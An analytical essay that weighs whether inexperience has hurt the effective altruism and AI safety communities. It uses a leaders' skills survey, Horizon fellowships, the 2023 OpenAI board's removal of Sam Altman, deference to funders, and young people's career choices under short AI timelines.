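Leaders in effective altruism (EA) want more experienced staff. In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run EA's core organisations and projects. Respondents rated the skills the movement should recruit for over the next five years from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy scored highest, averaging 6.8, while philosophical training averaged 3.0. Management, media experience and knowledge of government also scored well, but many technical skills scored lower.

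The respondents also estimated how much money would make up for leaving a job at their organisation unfilled. The average estimate was $1.45 million for a senior job and $272,000 for a junior one.

These answers fit the complaint that the movement lacks experience, but they don't prove it. The survey asked which skills were valuable, and a well-staffed organisation would also value a good manager more than a good assistant. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and their valuations typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The organisers had chosen attendees with a focus on EA's branding and funding, so the results may not apply to AI safety groups.

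The same leaders did not value seniority in every role. The median respondent thought that a professor at a top-20 university would have three times the lifetime impact of a typical attendee at an EA conference, assuming equal commitment to EA. The median estimate was the same for doctoral students in the top three machine learning programmes. Students have less influence today than professors but more working years left.

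Mentors seem scarce in AI safety research. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS research fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years. It also quotes Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote in 2024 that academics were drawn to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, partly because students needed advisers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to this subject "rediscover" existing methods. If they are right, inexperience is wasting some of the field's effort, and people with ten years' experience in language processing could help prevent this.

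The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical expertise in government and think tanks, runs two programmes that could bring in people from other careers. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises nine months of online training with a personal mentor. The mentors include Horizon fellows and alumni, some of whom may have only a few years' policy experience.

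Horizon's main fellowship suits people in mid-career better because it pays more. According to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, fellows receive $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, both more than MATS paid in 2023. Lawyers, doctors and engineers can apply without policy experience, so the programme can recruit people with long careers who may be as new to Congress as recent graduates.

### OpenAI's board

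In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

None of the four directors who made the decision was new to professional life. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner, a director at a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security, was 31, according to Fortune (2023). Altman was only 38. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, according to The Decoder (2024).

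The complaint about OpenAI's directors was that they knew too little about running a board. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, called the board "fairly small and inexperienced". More prominent directors, including Elon Musk and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, had already left. Laurie Yoler, who had sat on more than 25 company boards, told MacLellan that boards need a broad mix of experience to handle common problems, such as dealing with large partners and employees.

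Sutskever later agreed, saying in sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

Sutskever's account includes mistakes that an experienced director might have avoided. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati. He did not check her claims with several of the people they concerned, and said it hadn't occurred to him. He also hadn't expected OpenAI's staff to feel strongly about Altman's removal, but hundreds of them signed a letter asking the board to resign.

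Sutskever was one of the most accomplished AI researchers in the world, but these mistakes came from inexperience at investigating a colleague and predicting how a company would react, which a senior scientist may never have had to do.

His testimony has weaknesses as evidence. He was answering OpenAI's lawyer, and OpenAI had an interest in making the old board look incompetent. He still had a financial stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Inexperience is also a more comfortable explanation than bad judgement for someone who supported the dismissal and then changed sides.

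Another explanation is OpenAI's unusual structure. A nonprofit board controlled a company in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but the main investors had no board seats. The directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't stop investors and staff from following him elsewhere. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return. More experienced directors would have faced the same threat, although they might have prepared for it.

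Some of what looked like incompetence was deliberate secrecy. MacLellan's experts were astonished that the board had left out its own chair, Greg Brockman, and had not told investors. But Sutskever had written a critical memo about Brockman too, and feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. Although the final steps may have been rushed, Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with him.

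Whether experience would have helped also depends on whether Altman should have been removed. At a trial in 2026, Toner described a pattern of behaviour by Altman involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, told MacLellan that the board might have made the right decision and carried it out badly. More experienced directors might have handled the removal better, but they might also have kept Altman, which would have been the worse mistake if Toner was right.

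OpenAI's next board drew similar criticism. Its new members included Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive. Recruiters quoted in Fortune (2023) thought the board needed directors who knew more about AI and others with more governance experience, although critics can find some kind of experience missing from almost any small board.

The AI safety community did not make this decision alone. Toner had ties to it through Open Philanthropy, which provided nearly all her think tank's funding, but D'Angelo ran a technology company and Sutskever was a senior OpenAI employee.

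### Fellows in government offices

Critics have objected to Horizon's placements in Washington since 2023, but they say little about inexperience. In October of that year, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon was funding more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators leading AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

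The fellows' backgrounds were more technical than political. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, most came from AI and biotechnology. One joined a senator's office directly from OpenAI. None of these reports gives the fellows' ages or years of work experience.

The critics quoted in Politico mainly objected to who paid the fellows and what they might promote. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, worried that a focus on human extinction would draw attention away from present harms such as bias. The Washington Examiner later criticised Horizon over its links to effective altruism, which, like the other objections, would apply to fellows of any age.

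Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's principles on AI, came closer to blaming youth. He said it was clever of the movement to reach students early, because their views would then be "locked in place for a long time". His claim is about a cohort effect rather than inexperience.

A second Politico feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, describes effective altruists in Washington as overwhelmingly young and compares their fervour to that of religious converts rather than policy professionals. But it doesn't identify a decision that went wrong because a fellow was inexperienced. Older people also supported the disputed proposals it cites, such as licences for AI companies.

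If proposing to license AI was a mistake, people with government experience made it too. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at the RAND Corporation who had worked in the Biden White House, drafted a licensing plan and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had overseen technology and security policy at the National Security Council, recommended licensing to a House committee.

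Senator Martin Heinrich's office also said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar answer. Offices have an obvious reason to say this, but Congress normally uses young staff this way. Horizon's supporters and critics agreed that the fellows had influence largely because Congress employed so few people who understood technology. The likely alternative to a fellow was often an experienced aide who knew little about AI, rather than an experienced AI expert.

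### Mistakes without a comparison

People choose cases like these because something went wrong or because they dislike the result. Journalists rarely write about a board of novices that makes a sensible decision, or ask how often experienced boards mishandle the dismissal of a chief executive. Without those other cases, nobody can tell whether inexperience made failure more likely.

The Life-Veterans post blamed EA's failure to investigate Sam Bankman-Fried on inexperienced leaders, but experience in judging founders did not protect Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-established investment firms, which put more than $200 million into FTX and wrote off the entire investment. Charities and investors have different reasons to investigate him, so a closer comparison would include experienced charity leaders who took or refused his money.

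Even when inexperience raises the risk of failure, it may not have caused a particular one. Suppose that inexperienced leaders get 30 percent of major decisions badly wrong and experienced leaders get 20 percent wrong. Replacing the first group with the second would prevent only a third of the first group's mistakes:

(30 − 20) / 30 = 1/3

A journalist who blamed inexperience for all of those mistakes would be wrong about two thirds of them. A researcher would need to compare nearly 300 decisions from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size. Sutskever's testimony illustrates how inexperience might do harm, but two or three famous cases are too few to estimate how often it does.

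### Deference to funders and mentors

Young people could also make mistakes by trusting the community's leaders too much. They often depend on those leaders for jobs and grants. Even without that pressure, someone new to a difficult subject may sensibly assume that a well-known researcher understands it better.

Deference that makes sense for each newcomer can still leave the community with little independent judgement. If *n* people give estimates that are equally reliable and have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average is only as informative as this number of independent estimates:

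*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If fifty people's judgments have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent judgments. Recruiting another fifty people who learn from the same mentors would barely change that.

The evidence that people defer consists only of impressions from people in the field. Ole Jorgensen told McLean that many people probably defer without realising it, and Turner complained of "hero worship" towards a few leading thinkers. Daniel Filan disliked the tendency to ask for the "community-approved" way of doing things. McLean asked his experts to give their own views rather than defer, so their disagreements may understate how much people normally defer.

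Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. According to Transformer, a small circle of donors with ties to EA funds MATS and ARENA, training programmes that prepare people for this kind of research. But people may also have chosen the subject because it was promising. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing what applicants wanted to study before they met a mentor or funder with what they studied afterwards.

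Dependence on donors affects experienced people too. Several AI and biosecurity researchers would talk to Politico about EA's influence only anonymously, because they feared that EA-linked funders would retaliate or that they would lose their funding. Nancy Connell, an experienced biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed staff to emphasise catastrophic risks to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that it had begun working on large-scale threats long before its first grant from the foundation. If Connell is right, secure funding may do more than further experience to help researchers think independently.

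### Older leaders and conflicts of interest

More experienced people made many of the main decisions behind the strategy that the community's young members are blamed for. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supplied much of the money. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing about dangerous AI for about twenty years by the time Congress took up the subject in 2023. The founders of the leading AI companies made the choices that five of McLean's experts regretted.

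Yudkowsky's long tenure in AI safety answers the charge of youth better than the charge of inexperience. He founded MIRI about 25 years ago, but he has not had a long career in government or industry. Someone can work in AI safety for decades and still know little about how legislation is passed.

Newcomers may also be free to do things that established staff cannot. Three of McLean's experts thought the community was too close to the AI companies. Researchers at these companies may have a financial interest in their employer's success and may face limits on what they can say after leaving. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start. A new researcher at a university does not have to please an AI company. But newcomers can have conflicts of interest too, as Stretton argued about fellows whose salaries came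 from a foundation with ties to AI companies.

Employees of AI companies now express some of the same fears as the young campaigners. Marketplace reported in 2026 that insiders were giving alarmingly high estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. These estimates are evidence against blaming the fear on inexperience, but they don't show that the community has a good plan, because engineers who understand the danger may be no better than students at persuading senators to act.

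Experienced people also disagree about whether the AI safety community should build alliances with people who worry about jobs and surveillance. Alex McCoy, a political organiser, told Transformer that the community must do so. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on such alliances would lose sight of existential risk and weaken the credibility the community gets from its experts.

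### Decisions about their own lives

People who expect powerful AI soon also change their own plans in ways that can look naive to someone who expects a normal career. At the San Francisco picnic where Marketplace met Matthew Khoriaty, Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, said she was questioning her plans to get a PhD. Elliot Callender had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month and intended to spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

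The reporter spoke to only some of the roughly two dozen people who came to discuss slowing AI down. Their answers can't show how common such decisions are, or whether young people make them more often than older people with the same beliefs.

Callender also said that he crosses the road in front of oncoming cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit. He thought this would be a bad trade if he expected to live much longer. That holds if every second of life counts equally and being hit means death. Someone with 60 years left, or about 1.9 billion seconds, would lose 19 seconds of expected life by taking that risk, while someone with five years left would lose fewer than two.

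But the conclusion requires a very confident forecast. If *p* is the probability that AI kills him in five years, and he otherwise has 60 years left, the expected number of years he has left is:

5*p* + 60(1 − *p*)

Saving ten seconds is worth the risk only if expected remaining life is below about 32 years, which requires *p* to be above about 51 percent. His estimate of the risk also looks low for walking in front of moving cars. If the risk were one in 10 million, saving ten seconds would not be worth it even for someone with five years left.

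Decisions about doctorates are less extreme, but they depend on a forecast in the same way. As an invented example, suppose that a doctorate takes six years, halves what a researcher contributes during that time, and then makes her 30 percent more productive for 30 years. She loses the equivalent of three years' work and gains nine. If *p* is now the probability that AI makes her research pointless by the time she graduates, the doctorate is worthwhile when:

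9(1 − *p*) > 3

This holds as long as *p* is below two thirds. She could think AI will probably overtake her before she graduates and still have good reason to enrol. Skipping the doctorate makes sense if she is more than two thirds confident, or if the next few years of research matter much more than later ones.

Some of these choices are easier to reverse than others. Khoriaty, who chose a fellowship over Amazon, could probably return to software engineering if AI progress slowed. A student who leaves in the fifth year of a doctorate may find it much harder to go back.
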